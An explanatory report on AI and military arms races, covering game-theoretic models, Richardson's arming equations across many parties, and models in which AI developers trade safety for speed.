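# When AI or military competition becomes an uncontrolled race among many parties

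## What counts as an arms race, and as an uncontrolled one

An arms race is a build-up by two or more rivals in which each adjusts its pace to the others'. The usual examples are the battleship programmes of Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Over the past decade or so, politicians, generals and company executives have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies in the United States and China, with varying degrees of government backing, are trying to build ever more capable systems. The common worry is that the rivals will reach an outcome none of them wanted, and that none of them will be able to stop.

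People use the phrase "arms race" loosely, though, to describe a country that arms for reasons of its own, companies that compete for customers, and a contest to reach a goal first. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they end in different ways.

### Answering a rival, or just building

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This definition excludes many build-ups. A government may order warships to help its industry or reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain number regardless of what other states do. Huntington's example is the United States Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reference to any other power. Such a build-up ends when the government has what it wants or runs out of money,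 without needing a rival's agreement.

Huntington went further and called the idea of a "general" race among many powers a fallacy. He thought that what looks like one is either a set of unrelated build-ups or the sum of several two-sided quarrels. His own list of thirteen races gives some reason to doubt this. Germany appears in three that overlapped in the 1930s, against France and the Soviet Union on land and against England in the air. Forces that Germany raised against one rival could also threaten the others, so no pair could safely settle its own race while ignoring the rest. The definition above therefore allows any number of rivals, and they don't have to be states. Colin Gray, in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971), pointed to the Ulster and Irish Volunteers, two groups within one country that armed at the same time between 1910 and 1914. "Party" here means any state, company or group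 able to affect the race by its own choices.

Some scholars also define an arms race by how fast military spending grows. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes his test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 required spending on both sides to grow by more than 10 percent a year in real terms, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. Military AI clearly fails this test. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the budget, and in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1 percent. These figures are a fair reply to anyone who thinks military AI is straining national budgets. But a test of total spending measures only that strain, and a country can still respond to a rival's every move with a small programme.

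### Customers and finishing lines

Most of the money in AI is private, and *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes an industry that is driven by profit and measures success by revenue and market share. Companies watch and respond to their rivals, as states in an arms race do, but the stakes and oversight differ. A company that loses in a market loses sales, whereas a state that loses an arms race may lose its safety. Markets also usually have an authority above them, which states lack. Scharre notes that when automated trading caused sudden crashes on stock exchanges, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading for everybody.

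A race to a finish line is different because it ends when somebody wins. Economists have modelled such races since about 1980, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews their work. In these models, firms choose how much to spend on research, and their spending affects how soon the new technology arrives. The finish line in the space race was a Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has no finish line, because knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI said little about how its first "reasoning" model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

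A race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have a finishing line, a point at which one country has won. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and it might speed up its own improvement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first country to build it could gain a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a lead. The question is unsettled, but a government that believes there is a finishing line will race to reach it anyway. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al., 2026).

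AI competition mostly resembles an open-ended technology race that began as a market and includes some arms racing. Scholars roughly agree. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, but accept that its military applications could produce one. The mix of commercial and state competition can also change. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players fell into races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states.

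### Three tests for an uncontrolled race

"Uncontrolled race" is this report's own working definition and not an established term. A race is uncontrolled when it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Each party's pace responds to the pace of the others.
2. No limit holds. There may be a treaty or a promise, but the parties break it or find a way round it.
3. No single party, and no pair of parties, could end the race by its own decision.

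To "end" the race means to halt every party's build-up, not just one's own. "Could" means having the power to do this, whether or not anyone is willing to use it.

Two neighbouring states that each order more missiles whenever the other does, with no treaty between them, meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the two governments could end the race by signing an agreement. Suppose instead that four companies are developing powerful AI and no effective law binds any of them. The two largest agree to stop, but the other two carry on, partly to compete with each other, and begin to catch up, so the first two start again. This race is uncontrolled, but it would not be if the two largest also owned the only factory for the necessary chips, because they could then halt everyone.

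Under this definition, a race between two parties never counts as uncontrolled, however frightening it gets. The definition concerns how many parties must agree to stop a race, not how likely the race is to end in disaster. It is also stricter than the standard used in much of the writing on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes companies and countries as trapped in a race that none of them can slow on its own. Even if that is true, the United States and China might be able to slow it together.

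### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations for why rivals keep racing when all of them would prefer to stop. Both rely on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested the game on two colleagues for 100 rounds in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The story about prisoners was added later. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

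| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back.

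In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers racing if the other races. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranked the outcomes for states this way:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
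| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the parties reach depends on trust. If the numbers are treated as amounts, and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half. Adding parties makes restraint harder, even when everybody wants it. If A faces three others who decide independently, and a single racer among them changes A's payoffs as much as B racing did, then *p*³ must exceed one half, so A must be about 79 percent sure of each of them.

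It can be hard to tell which game a government thinks it is playing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. In it, W. G. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain if only Britain built, would suffer if only Russia built, and would waste its money but be otherwise no worse off if both built. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither country built, which is the case that distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

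Writers on AI also disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both countries, a country that pauses for safety always loses security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) analyses the race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Adding a bad enough shared catastrophe to the payoffs turns the first game into the second, and theories of arming give the exact threshold.

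A stag hunt offers more hope than a prisoner's dilemma, but the parties still need verification, meaning a way to check that the others are keeping to a limit. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that they learn how to attack. Jervis points out that mutual restraint can also become worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties expect to play it repeatedly with no fixed end. Neither game necessarily fits every arms race, however, and the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* finds little evidence that every race follows the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

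### The security dilemma

Even states that want nothing from each other can start an arms race, because one state's defensive measures can make others less safe and lead them to arm. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also seize German colonies and block German trade, whatever Britain intended.

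Jervis held that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the two apart. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own, the rival's next step is smaller still, and the build-up levels off. Jervis's example of a weapon that is recognisably defensive is the submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Such missiles are poor weapons against other submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's, and neither had to respond. Where attack has the advantage and preparations for it look just like preparations for defence, arms races are likely and a crisis gives each side a reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this because its leaders believed attack had the advantage, although trenches and machine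 guns actually favoured the defender.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI much better than "arms race" does. AI seems to worsen the dilemma on Jervis's second point, the difficulty of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles, and that the same technology can strengthen a country's cyber defences or break into someone else's. Experts disagree on his first point, whether attack has the advantage over defence. Some fear that AI will find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts.

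### How a race ends in catastrophe

A race can cause harm in four main ways. First, a party may skip safety work to save time and then suffer an accident. Scharre recounts, for example, that the developers of the American V-22 aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. Second, a party that sees a rival close to a decisive weapon may attack first, and Arbel and Tokson warn that it might do so with nuclear weapons. Third, people may lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and Rendall and colleagues stress that all humanity could then lose the race. Fourth, dangerous technology may spread to people who misuse it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that it could reach weaker states and terrorists through arms racing and through open-weight models, which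 anyone can download and run.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No race to AGI has finished, so all the evidence about how one would end is indirect. Mathematical models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and the missing catastrophe term above shows how much the results can depend on them. Experiments such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) let researchers observe real people's choices, but those choices don't put a country at risk.

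Past arms races had real stakes, but there are few of them, and even the closest comparisons to AI are imperfect. Hatz lists differences between AI and nuclear weapons that directly affect control, including the large role of private developers and the difficulty of detecting software. Statistical studies pool past races, so their results depend a good deal on how each race was classified. For example, Huntington dates the Anglo-German naval race from 1898 to 1912, and the editor of a 1987 reprint of his essay classed it among the races that "petered out", though the two countries were at war by 1914.

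The recorded conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence on whether there is an AI race. However, the record covers only a few years, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that companies' internal systems, which are often private, are more advanced than the ones they release. Outsiders trying to judge whether one developer is responding to another are therefore often looking at products that both developers have already surpassed internally.

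## Theories of arming among two states and among many

The best-known mathematical theory of arms races comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began work on it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Richardson treated arming as a reaction to the arms of others. He used this idea to work out when a race levels off, and found that the answer depends on how many parties there are. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the place of his equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in the study of markets.

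### Reaction, burden and grievance

Let *x* be one state's level of arms and *y* its rival's. In Richardson's model, the first state's arms grow at a yearly rate of

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

The term *ky* is the state's reaction to its rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the state adds its own. The term *ax* is the burden of the state's own arms, which Richardson called "fatigue". Because arms cost money, a state that already has many adds to them more slowly, or cuts them. Grievance, *g*, is a constant push to arm that doesn't depend on either state's arms. The rival has an equation of the same form, with its own three constants.

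These terms cancel out, and the state stops adding arms, when *x* = (*k*/*a*)*y* + *g*/*a*. The ratio *k*/*a* is the share of its rival's arms that the state wants to match in the long run. With *k* = 0.4 and *a* = 1, it wants 40 percent of what the rival has, plus *g*. If both states have these values, they level off where *x* = 0.4*x* + *g*, at about 1.7*g* each. If *k* were greater than *a*, each would always want more than the other had, and neither would stop adding arms.

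### Adding parties

Now suppose that *n* identical parties each react to all the others. When everyone has arms of *x*, each party faces rival arms of (*n* − 1)*x*, and its own arms grow at the rate

*k*(*n* − 1)*x* − *ax* + *g*

Growth stops when *x* = *g* / (*a* − *k*(*n* − 1)). This is a positive number only if *a* is greater than *k*(*n* − 1). Parties that start with unequal arms don't change the result, because in this model the gap between any two of them shrinks over time. With *k* = 0.4 and *a* = 1 as before:

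| Parties | *k*(*n* − 1) | Where each party's arms level off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | about 1.7*g* |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5*g* |
| 4 | 1.2 | no ceiling |

When four parties all have the same level, each wants 20 percent more than that level, plus *g*, so they cannot all have what they want. This happens only because there are more parties, since none has become more hostile or more willing to spend.

Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable race even though each pair would be stable on its own. With *k* = 0.6, for example, any two parties level off at 2.5*g*, but three never level off. A diplomat who assessed each of the three rivalries separately would miss the instability. This is another reason to doubt Huntington's view of many-sided races.

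Arms can't grow forever. Richardson thought runaway growth could lead to war, and Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. The values 0.4 and 1 are only illustrative. Richardson did estimate values for the ten-nation arms race of 1935, but he relied on his own judgment from years of following the newspapers and the radio.

One party or a pair might still be able to end a race that has no ceiling, so such a race isn't necessarily uncontrolled. If one of the four parties freezes its arms at a level *z*, the other three level off at 5*g* + 2*z* each. This ends the race but leaves the party that froze with fewer arms than each of its rivals. If it froze at 10*g*, each rival would end up with 25*g*. With these numbers, any four parties that remain free to react will keep arming without limit. Even two parties freezing together therefore could not stop a race among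 six, which is the smallest number for which this is true.

### What the effect of numbers rests on

These results assume that each party responds to the combined arms of all its rivals, which makes sense for a state whose rivals might attack it together. But if each party responds only to its strongest rival, the reaction term is *kx* however many parties there are, and each party's arms level off at 1.7*g* whether the race has two parties or twenty. If each party responds to its two strongest rivals, as Britain's naval policy did before 1914, each party's arms level off at 5*g* in a race among three, and further entrants don't change that level. The number of parties could then matter only indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include one that arms very heavily.

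It is unclear which rule fits AI. A company that wants to be first needs to beat only its fastest rival, so the strongest-rival rule seems to fit it better. A tenth competitor well behind the leaders may not make it hurry. A government that fears a hostile coalition has more reason to add up its rivals' strength.

Alliances can also limit arming, because allies usually don't arm against each other. If four parties form two alliances of two, each party faces only two rivals and its arming levels off at 5*g*, whereas without alliances all four would arm without limit.

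The burden term is also weak because it assumes that arms become harder to add as they accumulate, while some technologies get cheaper to extend the more of them a country has. Smith cites a 1999 argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that such technologies should mean the end of Richardson's approach. The leader in such a technology tends to pull further ahead, and weaker parties turn to other methods, such as terrorism. AI that helps to build better AI would be one of these technologies. There may also be several levels at which arms could settle, and an arms control agreement might then move everyone from a high level to a low one.

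### Three parties who each want parity

Three parties can also want things that are impossible to have at the same time. Suppose A wants to match B and C combined, in case they join forces, while B and C each want to match A:

- A = B + C
- B = A
- C = A

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives A = 2A, which is true only if A is zero, so no positive levels satisfy all three. If all three start at 100, A builds up to 200, B and C follow to 200, A goes to 400, and so on. With only A and B, any equal level would satisfy both.

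Any arms treaty among three rival states leaves at least one of them weaker than a possible opponent or alliance. If the treaty sets equal levels, A is outnumbered two to one when B and C combine. If it gives A twice as much as each of the others, B and C are individually outmatched. The results in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) suggest that an open alliance may be less dangerous than a suspected one. When all three nations oppose one another, each fears that the other two will ally, and the race escalates uncontrollably. When two of them openly ally against the third, arms rise until the weaker side comes close to parity and then fall.

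The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likewise holds that a nuclear competition among three states is harder to stabilise than one between two, and the United States, Russia and China are now in a three-way competition. But states can aim for something other than parity, and the contradiction disappears if each is content with nuclear missiles on submarines, as in Jervis's example.

### When restraint becomes an equilibrium

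Richardson wrote that his equations describe only "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory assumes that people do think, but writers who apply it to AI often conclude that states would race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, argued in 2026 that restraint makes sense for a country only if it puts the probability of doom well above 50 percent.

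*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, answers both of them with a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. The winner loses control with probability *p*, and then each side loses *D* instead. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

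Suppose A expects its rival to hold back. A gets 0 by also holding back, and (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* by racing alone. Holding back is better if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50 percent is correct only for somebody who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more.

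The table shows A's payoffs on either side of the threshold, with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival races | −14 | −26 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent and a stag hunt at 20 percent. In both columns, though, A prefers to race if the rival races, because the risk of doom is then present anyway and A can affect only who wins. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium on both sides of the threshold.

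A also can't be certain what its rival will do, so a *p* just above the threshold isn't enough to make restraint the better choice. In this model, restraint is better only if A's confidence that its rival will restrain itself exceeds (1 − *p*)*W* / *pD*. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, A must be almost certain of its rival's restraint when *p* is just over 10 percent, about 81 percent sure when *p* is 12 percent, and 44 percent sure when *p* is 20 percent.

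### Testing the assumptions

The essay notes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. That is a good answer to the claim that fear of losing makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but Aschenbrenner's worry still applies to trust, because A needs more of it to show restraint when losing would be worse. If the harm from losing is 50 instead of 10, the confidence that A needs before showing restraint rises from 44 to 71 percent at *p* = 20 percent.

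The threshold depends on the value of standing still, which the essay sets at zero. A leader who thinks a pause would lead to deaths, because AI would have found cures for diseases, will agree to one only at a higher probability of doom. If standing still has a value of −5 on the scale above, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 percent.

A more problematic assumption is that *p* stays the same whether one side races or both do. A party that breaks a pause while everyone else keeps to it has a head start and may use the time to be careful. If *p* is 20 percent in a close race but 5 percent for a party that races alone, A again does better by racing when its rival holds back. A government could therefore believe that the race is very dangerous and still be tempted to break an agreement against it.

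Two-country models that start from different assumptions find a similar threshold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that AGI will arrive anyway and that countries choose only whether to hurry. Hurrying raises a country's chance of being first but imposes a shared cost. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and hurrying alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, its expected gain is 20 before the shared cost. If that cost is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries hurry and one in which neither does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

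In some models, a large enough danger even removes the racing equilibrium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state which "pauses" puts safety first but keeps some chance of winning. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing is better even if the rival races. The 8.9 threshold depends on their unusual definition of a pause, since a state that had really stopped could not win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. If the hazard is high enough, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even though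 its rival never does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disagrees with all of this. In a nuclear standoff, it argues, a country that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a country would have to gain before it struck first. In its model of the AGI race, waiting has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. A party therefore faces the same expected harm whether or not it waits, and the size of that harm does not affect its decision. The disagreement is about what would happen if one party held back. The prospect of catastrophe is a very good reason for restraint if the rival would hold back too, but no reason if somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway. It is much easier to believe that somebody will go ahead when there are ten parties than when there are two and restraint depends on one relationship.

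### Counting on nine rivals instead of one

Suppose each party to an agreement complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. In an agreement between two, each can be 95 percent sure that its rival is complying. In an agreement among ten, each has nine rivals, and the probability that all nine comply is 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent. To be 95 percent sure that all nine are complying, a party would have to be about 99.4 percent sure of each.

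This can make a workable agreement unworkable. If the probability of doom is 12 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a party needs to be about 81 percent sure that nobody else is racing. When each rival is 95 percent likely to comply, a party can be that sure with one rival or even three, but not with nine. With nine, it does better to race, assuming that one cheat among them would harm it as much as a single rival that cheated. Every party can make the same calculation, so they might all race even though each was likely to comply.

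This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals act independently. If all nine tend to comply or cheat together, perhaps because the same inspectors watch them all, the chance that all nine comply could be much closer to 95 percent. An agreement among ten parties may also depend on only two or three of them, because a country without the chips to build a dangerous system can't win the race, so its promise hardly matters. Concentrating verification on the few parties that could win may therefore do more good than spreading the same effort over everyone.

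Countries may show more restraint when they face the same decision repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, with a chance that AGI arrives in each. Each country threatens to hurry in every later round if the other ever hurries. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Among many parties, the threat is harder to target because no country can race against the cheat alone, so hurrying to punish one country also endangers the eight that kept their word.

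### Building for reasons at home

The main objection to the theories so far is that parties mostly don't arm in response to one another. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, called the action-and-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" in 1990. He argued that a country's own armaments policy drives its build-up, and that research on the histories of individual weapons shows this. In the same year, Nils Petter Gleditsch listed many other explanations, including interest groups, authoritarian rule, leadership of an alliance and the momentum of technology. If these explanations are right, an agreement with a rival may achieve little, because shipyards, laboratories and ministries at home will still push for the weapons. An AI company could likewise keep expanding to satisfy its investors even if its competitors slowed down.

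Richardson's own evidence doesn't settle whether rivals arm in response to each other. He found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took this as support for his equations. But as Smith explains, the spending of two countries could follow the same curves if each country's arms industry pushed for more every year, regardless of what the other country did. The same could happen if both countries were responding to a third.

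Later researchers tried to measure the reactions directly by testing whether one country's spending helps to predict another's. They had to choose a measure of arms, a time lag and an exchange rate, and these choices could change the answer. Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. In one of the better cases, the military spending of India and Pakistan seemed to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

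The weak results are a serious problem for forecasting a race with Richardson's equations, but they are less damaging to the basic idea that rivals respond to one another. Spending is a poor measure of what a military can do, and a state may answer a rival's new missile with a different weapon, or years later, in ways that yearly budgets don't show. However, a researcher who keeps trying new measures can probably find a reaction even if there is none.

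Domestic pressure and reaction to rivals can also work together. In Richardson's model, a domestic lobby raises *g*. Suppose a lobby in one country of the three-party race above raises its *g* by 1. If no country reacted to the others, only that country's arms would rise, by 1. With *k* = 0.4, its arms eventually rise by about 2.1 and those of each rival by about 1.4. The original cause is domestic, but reaction accounts for more than half of the increase in the first country's arms and all of the increase in its rivals' arms.

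The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a rival stops arming. A state that arms in response to others should slow down when they do, perhaps after a delay, while a state that arms for domestic reasons should continue. Periods when a party slowed or stopped are therefore more informative than years when every party was building, because both explanations predict rising totals in those years.

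## Models of AI developers who trade safety for speed

In the theories covered so far, each party chooses how many arms to hold or whether to race at all. A company building AI must also decide how carefully to work, for example how long to test a system before moving on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a small model of this decision that many later papers extend.

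### A race in which caution costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

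Suppose developer A has a capability of 1.5 and developer B has 1.2. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, A wins by 0.7 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If B cuts its safety level to 0.4, its score rises to 0.8 and it wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 10, the gaps in ability between teams are usually too large for a team to close even by taking no precautions. If µ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions nearly always wins.

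A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. The *n* teams then have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

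- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous.

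### Why knowledge raises the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the fewest precautions.

If every team's capability is public, the result depends only on the capability gap between the two strongest teams, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

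The table shows the overall risk of disaster when µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger in both rows. When enmity is 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses *c*/*n*, while a team that knows nothing chooses µ/*n*. Even the strongest possible team is then only as careful as every team would be if none knew anything, and all the others are less careful. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by neglecting safety, since it will probably lose the race anyway. With public information, the danger comes from near ties between the top two teams, whose average gap in capability is 0.67 when there are two teams but only 0.33 when there are five.

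Lower enmity reduces all these risks. At *e* = 0.5, the figures for five teams fall to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Low enmity can also make public information safer than private information. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public.

Complete ignorance was always the safest case, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That assumption is much less realistic now that developers can test their own models against the ones their rivals sell.

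More teams usually mean more danger in this model, but there can be an exception when capabilities are private. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If µ is large enough, this outweighs the extra pressure on each team. At *e* = 1, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3, but by then the risk is only about 2.5 percent in either case. The exception applies only to races that are already fairly safe, so it is a poor reason to welcome more competitors into a dangerous one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms also shifts those resources from safety to speed.

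### When openness makes a race safer

The harmful effect of public information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. When two teams are nearly level, that rule lets a tiny cut in safety decide the whole race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning:

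probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent when *m* is 1, to 65 percent when *m* is 6, and to 99 percent when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Lower decisiveness generally makes the race safer, but it helps most when capabilities are public. Rivals who know they are close cut corners when even small cuts make a large difference, so they quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that believe they are behind, and their incentives change more slowly. In a worked example with enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above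 6, and safer when it is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures, because nobody knows early on which efforts will pay off. If so, openness about capabilities would be good advice at the start of a race and bad advice near the end. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, so a government couldn't tell when to change its policy. The paper's historical examples are weaker than its mathematics. One is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which publicly revealed a close race and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. That is good evidence that the United States hurried, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up safety.

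They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which seems particularly doubtful for AI, since developers who come second also train and test powerful systems. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the risk in the table's safest case, two teams with no information, rises from zero to 50 percent. At maximum enmity, a state gains nothing from a safe world in which its rival has won, so it values its own precautions only if it wins. Because those precautions now protect it only half as much, it takes fewer of them.

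### Laggards, and safety gains spent on speed

In the 2013 model with public information, a large gap between the leader and the laggard makes the race safe because the leader can take precautions and still win, whatever the laggard does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a gap can also be more dangerous than a tie.

In one model, two states learn about a technology in three steps over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. The technology is perfectly safe at the highest level of knowledge, so waiting reduces the danger, but it also gives the rival time to win.

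A laggard that badly wants to avoid losing, and whose technology has a reasonable chance of working, deploys immediately at full risk because it expects the leader to finish first. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a version it understood better, so the race would become safer as the gap closed. A laggard that minds losing less or has worse technology prefers to wait, and in that case a gap is safer than a tie.

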